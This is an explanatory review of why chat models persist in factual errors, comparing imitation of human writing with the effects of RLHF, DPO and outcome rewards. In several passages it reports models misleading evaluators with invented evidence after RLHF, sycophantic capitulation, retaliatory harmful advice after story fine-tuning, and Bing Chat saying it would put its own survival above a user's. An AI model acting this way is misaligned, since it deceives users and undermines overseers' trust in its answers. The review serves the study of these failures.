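# Why language models defend their errors: imitation of human text or the effect of post-training

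## What persistence in error is and how a chat model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and hold a conversation. They make factual mistakes, and when a user points one out, they sometimes defend the false claim. One explanation is that the models imitate the human writing they learn from, and people often defend what they have said. Another is that the later training encourages it, because people or automatic graders score the model's replies and may score a confident answer higher than an admission of error.

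Persistence in error is keeping or defending a false claim after someone has challenged it. Suppose a user asks a chat model how many moons Mercury has, and the model answers that it has one. The user objects that Mercury has none. The model replies that the figure refers to a small companion body that some catalogues list as a moon. No such body exists, so the model has defended one false claim with another. If the model had instead replied that it was wrong and that Mercury has no moons, it would have made a concession, which means correctly admitting that one's earlier claim was wrong.

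If the model had correctly answered "none", then apologised and agreed when the user insisted on one, it would have capitulated, meaning that it dropped a correct answer because someone objected. Capitulation is one form of sycophancy, the wider tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A concession and a capitulation can be worded identically ("You're right, I made a mistake"), so a reader has to check the facts about Mercury to distinguish them. Anyone who measures how readily a model admits error therefore also has to measure how readily it gives up correct answers, because a model that always yields would get a perfect score on the first test.

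If the user never objects and a later reply mentions Mercury's moon again, this is plain repetition, probably because the earlier answer is still part of the text that the model is continuing. Restating the claim after an objection, without arguing for it, is the weakest form of persistence.

People began asking about the cause as soon as ChatGPT appeared. On November 30, 2022, the day of its release, a user posted a conversation to an online forum in which ChatGPT had written that tequila has a relatively high sugar content. When the user quoted this back, ChatGPT apologised for being unclear and denied having suggested that tequila contains sugar. An apology for unclear wording is still persistence if it leaves the claim standing. One reader asked whether the model had learned to defend its mistakes because doing so was rewarded in training, or was just continuing the conversation in a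 likely way. Another answered that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had certainly used human feedback, but on a model already trained on ordinary text, so it was hard to know which kind of training was responsible.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model processes a very large corpus of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the corpus. Truth affects this average only indirectly, and if people often write a certain false sentence, a model that predicts it does better. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model. It continues whatever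 document it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, and it tends to continue a quarrel.

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training process for a family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar sources. The next phase, called midtraining, used a further 100 billion tokens. More than half of these were synthetic, mostly text that other language models had written or rewritten, including example instructions and worked reasoning. The team also ranked the web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included conversations between users and chatbots, so the pages were not a neutral sample. If the Olmo 3 base model defends its errors, this is therefore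 weaker evidence for the imitation of people than it looks, because some of what the model imitates is text from other models.

All training after this is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on example conversations that show the desired replies. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, drawing on suggestions from a model, according to OpenAI (2022). The SFT set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, has about 2.15 million prompts, and other models wrote most of the replies.

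When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it described a weakness of SFT that affects confidence. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a demonstration reflects what the human trainer knows. A trainer who is sure of a fact writes a confident answer, and a model that lacks the fact still learns to sound confident. According to The Decoder, John Schulman, one of the OpenAI researchers behind ChatGPT, argued that the example conversations should include some in which the assistant admits an error. He thought these examples could teach a model what an admission looks like but not when to make one, and that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for what it writes, is needed to teach the timing.

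Preference training pushes the model towards replies that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to score each reply so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people prefer. In the usual formula, if two replies have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Reinforcement learning then changes the chat model to produce higher-scoring replies, which are replies that the reward model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI acknowledged that during reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth", and that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

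A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model. It takes pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model as it was before this stage. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, the model writes no new answers during DPO, so it learns only from existing pairs. The preferences don't have to come from people. For many of the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took one reply from a large model and one from a much smaller model, and simply treated the large model's reply as better. A language model judged other pairs. Only 10,000 of the roughly 260,000 prompts belong to sets built as multi-turn conversations, where a user can dispute an earlier answer.

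Companies can also collect ratings from users. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward signal, which it believed had probably made the model more agreeable (quoted in Willison, 2025). If so, the reward encouraged capitulation, and anyone who attributes persistence to preference training has to explain why the same kind of score would produce both behaviours.

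In outcome training, a grader or checker rewards a reply or a finished task. For mathematics, Olmo 3's checker compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs test cases. For general chat, which makes up a little under a third of the Instruct model's prompts, another language model scores the reply between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. This score is closer to a preference than to a check of fact.

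At this stage, the model writes several replies to one prompt, and training makes each reply more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If four replies earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and they count as +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If all four earn the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal, and Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. This training can therefore directly strengthen only behavior that already appears in some of the model's replies, so it cannot reward conceding an error if the model never does so in its attempts.

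A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point during training. When developers release checkpoints, outsiders can ask a model the same question before and after each stage. The order of stages varies. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO. Olmo 3 also has a variant, RL-Zero, that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If RL-Zero defended errors that its base model concedes, neither the example conversations used in SFT nor the preference pairs used in DPO could be the cause.

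### What "comes from" can mean

A behaviour can relate to a stage of training in more ways than the two in the forum question, reward and likely continuation.

Persistence in error may already be present in the base model. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) gives an example from game playing. Showing a small OLMo 2 base model a record of a move that had just failed made it more likely to choose the same move again on 82% of the test items. In this case the effect came from pretraining, and preference training (DPO) removed most of it.

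A behaviour may also be largely missing from the base model and appear later in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports this for capitulation in conversation. Or the behaviour may be latent, so rare in the base model that few users would notice it, and become common with later training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident false answers through the training stages of one family of models. It finds them in 3.83% of cases at the last checkpoint, 13.7 times the base model's rate, so the base model's rate was about 0.3%.

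Calling a behaviour "latent" in a base model is informative only if the base model produces it at a measurable rate in some natural setting, such as when it continues a written argument. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any reply, so in a weaker sense everything a chat model does was latent in it. The phrases a chat model uses to defend itself almost certainly come from human writing, since that is where it learned its language. But that doesn't establish why it chooses them over "I was wrong", which is what the two explanations disagree about.

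Comparing checkpoints has limits too. Each stage changes the objective and the data together, so *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) treats such comparisons as observational, meaning that they show when a behaviour changed but don't isolate the effect of one training objective. The rate at which models change their answers can also mislead. Yao and colleagues separate a model's firmness, which is how far its preferred answer leads a rival in log-odds before anyone objects, from the push, which is how much an objection reduces that lead. The model switches to the rival only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A later checkpoint might therefore persist more often simply because training has made it surer of all its answers, right and wrong, even if it has no particular tendency to defend them.

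That last possibility is one of several simpler explanations that involve neither human habits nor a reward for stubbornness. The false claim may still be in the text the model is continuing and make the next reply more likely to agree with it. Or the model may not have the right answer. The table lists these alongside the two main explanations.

| | Imitation of people | Reward in post-training | Neither |
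|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Persistence already appears when the text reads like a dispute between people | Little or no persistence | Persistence appears wherever a false claim stands in the text or the model lacks the right answer |
| Later checkpoints | Little change, or a decline as the model moves away from ordinary human dialogue | A rise during preference or outcome training | Changes follow the model's knowledge and firmness |
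| Claims the model did not make | Any character in a dialogue defends its own claims more than other people's | The assistant defends its own claims more; other characters need not | No difference between its own claims and others' |
| Changed data or rewards | Persistence changes with the amount of self-justification in the training text | Persistence changes with what the score favours | Little effect, unless the change alters what the model knows or how firmly it answers |

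Some results would fit more than one column. A rise in persistence during SFT is hard to place because SFT is imitation, but often of another chat model whose habits may have come from reward. The third row is less decisive than it seems, since under both main explanations a chat model would treat its own claims differently from a stranger's. The explanations differ only in what they predict about the other characters in a dialogue. If a base model writes a stubborn customer as readily as a stubborn assistant, it seems to have learned this from human conversation. Post-training rewards the assistant's replies, so it would not directly make other speakers stubborn.

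## The case that models imitate people who defend their errors

The argument for imitation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human writing. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, points out that accurate prediction involves generating realistic dialogue between people. Human writing is full of disputes, from forum threads to quarrels in novels, in which someone makes a claim, someone else objects, and the first person replies. A model that predicts these replies well will defend a challenged claim about as often as the writers did, so later training doesn't have to add this tendency.

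### Why prediction favours the human rate

Take an invented case. After a false claim and an objection, 70% of the replies in a corpus defend the claim, 10% concede and 20% change the subject. How often people really concede in writing is a separate, empirical question. If a model gives these three kinds of reply the probabilities d, c and s, then its average loss, leaving aside the exact wording, is

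−0.7 ln d − 0.1 ln c − 0.2 ln s

The loss is smallest, at about 0.80, when d, c and s are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A model that conceded 80% of the time and split the rest equally between the other two responses would have a loss of about 2.09, so pretraining would push it back towards the writers' habits.

How often a model concedes depends on everything that comes before the reply. A good model predicts different rates of concession on a physics mailing list and in a family quarrel. The rate also depends on whether the model can tell that the claim is false. Many people who defend a disputed claim are right, and a model that can't tell their threads from those of people who are wrong will learn a single rate for both. Suppose people defend 90% of their true claims and 70% of their false ones, and that disputes about the two are equally common. The model would then defend its false claims 80% of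 the time, compared with 70% for people.

### How sampling can exaggerate the habit

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Developers often sharpen the probabilities first by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales them to add up to one, which favours tokens that were already likely.

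If this operation applied to the three kinds of reply in the invented case, the squares would be 0.49, 0.01 and 0.04, which rescale to about 91% defences, 2% concessions and 7% changes of subject. The ratio of defences to concessions would rise from 7 to 1 in the corpus to 49 to 1. A model could therefore seem much more stubborn than the people it learned from, even if no training favoured stubbornness.

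This calculation is idealised in two ways. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies acts on each exact wording, and a kind of reply may be common just because it can be worded in many ways. Suppose that defences come in 70 equally likely wordings and changes of subject in 20, while everyone who concedes writes the same sentence. If each defence and each change of subject has a probability of 0.01, the concession has a probability of 0.1. After squaring and rescaling, concessions make up about 53% of replies and defences about 37%.

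In practice, temperature also works on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from squaring the probabilities of whole sequences. Ordinary low-temperature sampling adds up the probability of everything that could follow a token, then squares the total. The result therefore depends heavily on how replies begin. If every defence began with "Actually", every concession with "Sorry" and every change of subject with "Anyway", the first token would determine the type of reply, and the proportions would again be 91%, 2% and 7%, however many wordings could follow. If defences opened in dozens of ways and concessions in only one, low temperature could make the model more likely to concede than people are. So sampling can exaggerate a human tendency, but showing that it does requires evidence about how people begin their replies.

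### The assistant as a character

The likelihood argument is about people in disputes, whereas the user of a chat model is talking to an assistant. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) connect the two with the idea of role play in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A developer can turn a base model into a chat partner by putting a hidden introduction before the conversation, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model continues this document like any other, and it plays the assistant because the most plausible continuation is what someone who fitted the description would write.

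Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance, and they compare it to an improvising actor. Each line of the conversation rules out some possibilities and leaves the rest open. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chat model that has agreed to "think of an object" hasn't chosen one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well.

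The same narrowing could make a model persist in error. Once it has confidently written that Mercury has a moon, a cautious character who would have admitted uncertainty no longer fits the text. The characters who still fit are those who confidently state false things, including people who are honestly mistaken or bluffing. If the model then defends the claim once, the characters more willing to concede also become less likely, so when it is challenged again, the text already describes someone stubborn.

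Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and called the effect of later fine-tuning unclear. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, extend the idea to post-trained assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit this view to several earlier writers, including Shanahan.

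Part of their evidence is behaviour that post-training had no obvious reason to encourage. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers have also found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training.

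Evidence of this kind shows that a finished assistant shares internal mechanisms with human characters. Showing that the pretraining text causes the assistant's behavior is harder, because it requires changing the text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) changed it for models of 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They describe the usual assistant as an "interpolation of voices" from the corpus, and wanted to add a better voice. They added short first-person reflections, written by another model to express a chosen set of values, to about a tenth of the documents. All the models then went through the same SFT.

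The models that saw these reflections throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first in moral dilemmas, while the others put learning and creativity first. Adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining did not change this ranking. The benefits shrank when the SFT conversations didn't match the new persona, so they also depended on the later training stage. Minder and colleagues tested values and resistance to harmful requests, and the text they added was written by a model. Their experiment makes it plausible that pretraining text can shape an assistant, but it doesn't establish that ordinary human arguments make one defensive.

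### Defending a claim without a motive

People who defend their errors usually have a motive, such as protecting their reputation or avoiding the discomfort of having been wrong. Psychologists have looked for signs of such discomfort in GPT-4o, but the imitation account doesn't depend on what they find, because a model can reproduce text shaped by human motives without having those motives.

Shanahan and colleagues make this argument about self-preservation. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. The researchers point out that almost everyone who uses "I" in the training text is a human with a body and a fear of death, so a model continuing human-like dialogue may write what a threatened person would. Face-saving could arise in the same way. People who have made a mistake often write "what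 I meant was" or "technically", so a model that has just written something false may continue with the same phrases. ChatGPT's apology for having been unclear about the sugar in tequila fits this pattern.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers experimental support. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character advises another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterward, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, and in none with users who stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. No one had rewarded the assistant for retaliating, and the stories contained no AI systems.

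In a second experiment, a model picked up a preference that the characters never stated. In these stories an adviser helps competently with spreadsheets while the narration hints, through body language, that the adviser likes or dislikes the work. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, at first chose a spreadsheet task over one involving emotional support 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after stories about advisers who liked spreadsheets and fell to 16% after stories about advisers who disliked them. A model can thus pick up a disposition from human characters and express it in a new way, as it would have to if it inherited face-saving from people. But the stories were artificial and concentrated, and when the researchers mixed similar stories with text resembling a pretraining corpus, a base model picked up much less from them.

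Shanahan and colleagues also suggest a way to tell apart two kinds of false statement, and their test could apply to defences too. If a model is making something up, its answer will vary a lot when the user regenerates it. If the model is playing an honest character but has wrong information in its weights, the answer will stay much the same. So a model that gives a different excuse each time for saying Mercury has a moon is inventing excuses to fit the role, while one that names the same companion body every time has probably learned a falsehood.

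### Falsehoods learned by imitation

The idea that models learn specific falsehoods from people is older than ChatGPT. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given a model's training text. It distinguished these from errors that come from learning the text badly, such as GPT-3's wrong answer to a multiplication problem. A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more popular misconceptions.

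"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful description of mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

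Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3 reliably got right, so the results might have reflected odd phrasing that happened to confuse it. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, which suggests that the phrasing wasn't the main problem. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the results.

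Lin and colleagues did not test extended conversations, so their results cover a model's first false answer, not its defence of that answer. But the two may be connected. People who believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis have argued for it online, so a model that learns the misconception was probably also trained on arguments for it. If this is right, models should defend popular misconceptions more fluently than errors they invent, such as a false date for an obscure battle.

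The finding that larger models are less truthful no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve with size. Chat models still did substantially better than base models of similar ability, so post-training appears to make models more truthful overall. Anyone who argues that post-training makes models defend their errors has to explain why it would reduce one kind of falsehood while encouraging models to defend others.

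The update also replaced the benchmark's multiple-choice format. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) had shown in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old format without seeing the questions. Models scored similarly on the old and new versions, so they probably hadn't exploited this flaw much.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, suggests how the trend may have reversed. In most families among the 63 base models compared, truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell as reasoning improved in small models, then rose as reasoning improved in larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family. Families with carefully selected training data showed no fall, though Amin could not fully separate the effect of the data from other changes in training. The results fit a version of the imitation account in which a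 strong model learns which kinds of writers tend to make which claims. It can then predict a superstition from a superstitious writer and an accurate answer from a careful one.

### The objection from polite experts

One objection is that developers condition the assistant to be polite and knowledgeable, and polite, knowledgeable writers may concede more often than the average person in an online argument. Suppose that in the invented corpus, polite experts who have made a false claim defend it 30% of the time and concede 60% of the time. A model that imitated them would usually concede, so if the assistant usually didn't, something other than imitation would have to explain why.

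*Story Imprinting* supports the premise that resemblance to the assistant matters. In one experiment's stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of cases and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. Advisers linked to elite universities passed on their habit in 49.6% of cases, compared with 21.7% for advisers from less prestigious ones, though the stories were otherwise the same. The behavior of surly forum users is therefore a poor guide to how the assistant will behave.

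One reply is that other characters still have a smaller influence. When the rival to the helpful adviser was a polite person asking for help, the assistant adopted that person's habit about 20% of the time and the adviser's about 30%. Another is that politeness may change how people defend a claim but not whether they defend it.

A better reply is that experts are usually right when a layperson contradicts them, so text by experts probably contains many patient, courteous explanations of why the objector is mistaken. A model can imitate this manner without having the knowledge that justified it, and so might patiently defend a false claim, such as that Mercury has a moon. The objection therefore doesn't refute the imitation account, but supporters of that account need to show how polite, knowledgeable writers respond when they are wrong, and whether the model can recognise that it is wrong.

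### What would count against imitation

The most direct test would compare a base model with the writers it learned from. Researchers could take real disputes over false claims, cut each one off just after the objection, and let the base model write the reply. If the model conceded much more often than the original writers did, that would be strong evidence against the likelihood argument. Researchers would need to sample the replies at a temperature of 1, because a lower temperature could raise or lower the concession rate.

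If models became more stubborn when only the reward had changed, that would also count against imitation. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports something close to this for single answers. Among answers that counted as deceptive both before and after preference training, the share that the model stated with high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on one test and from 8% to 37% on another. The model's reports of its own beliefs hardly changed. A defender of imitation could say that preference training had merely selected a more assertive human character. Even then, users would meet that character because of the reward, and human text would explain only why it was available.

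Large differences between companies' models would also weaken the case for imitation, to the extent that the models learned from similar text. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) had models revise research papers in response to a reviewer's comments. After one round, three GPT versions had retracted between 11% and 25% of the papers' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. The claims were other people's, so the result doesn't measure whether models persist in their own errors, but it shows that models can respond very differently to the same criticism. A general human habit can't explain that difference, though differences in the companies' undisclosed pretraining data might.

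Another test is whether a model writes other speakers as stubborn as the assistant. An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that this test is reliable only on a base model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the message, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training had changed what the model wrote for the user, so if a finished chat model writes a stubborn user, the stubbornness may not come from human writing.

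The character account is harder to refute than the likelihood argument. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then immediately corrected itself. They acknowledge that people online seldom reverse themselves like this over simple facts, but suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be true, but if any behaviour that people don't show can count as a failed portrayal, the account no longer predicts whether an assistant will defend an error or concede it. Before anyone tests the model, the account's supporters would have to specify the character, for example as a polite expert who lacks the relevant knowledge, and say how often such a person concedes.

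## The case that training rewards teach models to stand by their errors

The other explanation is that training rewards teach models to defend their errors, whichever character the assistant plays. A model that has finished pretraining can write both defences and admissions of error, and reward-based training makes whichever scores higher more common. If defending a false claim scores better than admitting the error, the model will learn to defend false claims, even if most people in its training text would have admitted the error. Preference training scores responses by what people like, while outcome training scores them by checking the result. People and automatic checkers make different mistakes, so each kind of training needs its own argument.

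### How a slight preference can become a strong habit

In RLHF the score comes from the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose raters compare many defences of disputed claims with admissions of error and pick the defence 60% of the time (an invented figure). The reward model fits these choices best if a defence scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than an admission.

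A model that only imitated the raters' choices would defend its claims 60% of the time. Training a model to maximise the score pushes it further, because the defence scores higher every time. RLHF usually limits this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is a reply's score, the best trade-off multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.1, the odds of defending rather than conceding become about 58 times higher. A model that originally conceded four times out of five would then defend its claims about 94% of the time.

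Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and different defences get different scores. But the calculation shows how reward, unlike imitation, can turn a slight majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour. DPO has the same optimum, so the argument applies to it too. It holds only if raters prefer defences to admissions, at least slightly.

### When standing firm pays

Suppose a user has disputed a model's claim, and the claim is true with probability p, given everything the model can tell. A reply that stands firm earns 1, unless the claim is false and the rater catches the error, in which case it earns 0. The rater catches a false claim with probability d. An admission of error earns c on average. A firm reply is both wrong and caught with probability (1 − p)d, so it earns 1 − (1 − p)d on average, and firmness pays when

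1 − (1 − p)d > c

With the invented values p = 0.3 and c = 0.6, the claim is probably false and raters score admissions fairly well. If raters catch 40% of errors, defending the claim earns 0.72, more than the 0.6 for admitting the error. If they catch 80%, defending it earns only 0.44, so the model does better by admitting the error. The two replies earn the same when raters catch about 57% of errors.

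The incentive to stand firm can remain even when the model can tell that its claim is certainly false. In that case p is 0 and the reward for firmness is 1 − d, which is still more than 0.6 whenever raters catch fewer than 40% of errors. Reward could therefore teach a model to defend a claim it has the information to reject.

An ideal rater would always know the truth and give 1 to a correct reply and 0 to an incorrect one. If the model's original claim has probability p of being true, its expected reward would be p for standing by the claim and 1 − p for admitting an error. The model would then do best by conceding exactly when its claim was more likely false than true. Real raters depart from this ideal if they miss errors or mark down correct admissions, perhaps because an admission reveals that the earlier answer was useless. How often they do either has to be measured, and most of the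 evidence concerns missed errors.

### How well raters catch confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask for an authoritative, persuasive tone in some outputs and a cautious, uncertain tone in others, and gave no such instruction for a third group. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

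The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors by 5.3 percentage points in the cautious texts, 16.2 in the ordinary ones and 22.3 in the authoritative ones. In the formula's terms, a confident tone lowered d. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

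Hosking and colleagues also collected ratings of overall quality, which correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed. This doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness, since better answers may sound surer. In a related analysis of ten kinds of error, refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reply that says "I was wrong, and I don't know the answer" is a little like a refusal, so raters may mark it down too, though they probably wouldn't if it supplied the right answer.

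None of these texts was a reply to an objection. A user who objects that Mercury has no moons tells the rater which claim to check, so raters probably catch more errors in a dispute than in an ordinary answer. Hosking and colleagues show that tone affects what raters notice, but we can't use their figures as values of d for a challenged claim.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on imperfect judgments. They gave a small Llama 2 model two-choice questions about long passages, and it had to choose an answer and argue for it. After the model went through RLHF, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a parallel experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

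After RLHF, people approved of the models' output more often, though its correctness barely improved. Wen's team looked at cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. With a reward model built for the task, the share of these answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

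RLHF also changed how the model argued. Before it, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards it argued more consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. A model that has learned to argue well for a false answer could use the same skill after an objection, but these examples don't show that, because no one had objected to the answers.

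Later work has weakened this evidence. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code had cut the passages very short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so its score could depend on little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

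Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and they saw no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. They re-ran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

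The two results fit the inequality fairly well. A model gets more reward for being persuasive when the grader can't check its claims, and for being right when the grader can. But poor checking wasn't enough by itself. When the ICLR Blogposts team restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore best read as an example of what can happen when a grader lacks the facts, and they probably overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

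### What reward models score

In RLHF, chat models train on a reward model's scores rather than directly on human ratings, so the reward model's biases matter as well. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured one of these biases in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of replies, one better than the other, from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They then added a line to each reply stating a random confidence level, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

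When two copies of the same reply differed only in a line stating confidence, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When the worse of two replies stated high confidence and the better one low, the reward models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they did without those lines. Similarly, on a multiple-choice test of common sense, chat models trained with RLHF or DPO mostly reported confidence near the top of the scale, while the versions from before preference training reported more varied levels of confidence.

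According to Leng and colleagues, the usual training data for reward models contain few replies with explicit confidence levels, so raters can't have taught the reward models much about how to score those levels. More likely, the reward models learned to favour text that sounds sure and applied that preference to replies that state a confidence level. Alternatively, the bias may predate the ratings. Developers usually build a reward model from a chat model that has gone through pretraining and SFT, so it may have absorbed the association between confidence and competence from human writing. In that case, the reward would still have made the chat model overconfident, but the reward model's bias would have come from imitating human text.

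All of this concerns how sure a model sounds. No published study seems to have directly measured how reward models score admissions of error, so any value of c for a real reward model is a guess. A cheap experiment could measure this. Researchers could collect disputes in which the facts are known, write two replies to each objection, one defending the claim and one conceding, and score both with several reward models. The two replies would be equally long and polite. The set would need to include true claims as well as false ones, because a reward model that always scored concessions higher would encourage models to abandon true claims. The results would show whether the preference for confidence extends to disputes.

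### The objection from agreement

People also like replies that agree with them. If preference training rewards agreement, it should teach a model to give way when a user objects rather than defend its error.

The evidence that preference training rewards agreement with the user is stronger than the evidence that it rewards stubbornness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. An authoritative manner came next in the main analysis, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely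 to be preferred. The effects were small, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

The behaviour of chat models at the time also fits the objection. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants factual questions and then challenged the correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A model like that would often concede when it was wrong, but only because it conceded to almost every challenge.

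One answer is that the reward depends on who gives it. The formula so far assumes that raters never reject a true claim. If they do so with probability f, the expected reward for standing firm is 1 − (1 − p)d − pf. A user who rates their own dispute with the model already thinks it is wrong, so both d and f are high. With invented values of 0.9 for d and 0.7 for f, standing by a claim that is 90% likely to be true earns only 0.28. If admitting an error still earns 0.6, training favours giving in.

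An outside rater who knows little about the subject has no such stake. With d at 0.4 and f at 0.05, standing by a claim that is only 30% likely to be true earns about 0.71, so training favours persistence. A company that mixes both sources of ratings could encourage both behaviours. But the model's only input is the conversation, so it can learn to treat the two situations differently only if the conversations differ, for example in how sure the user sounds.

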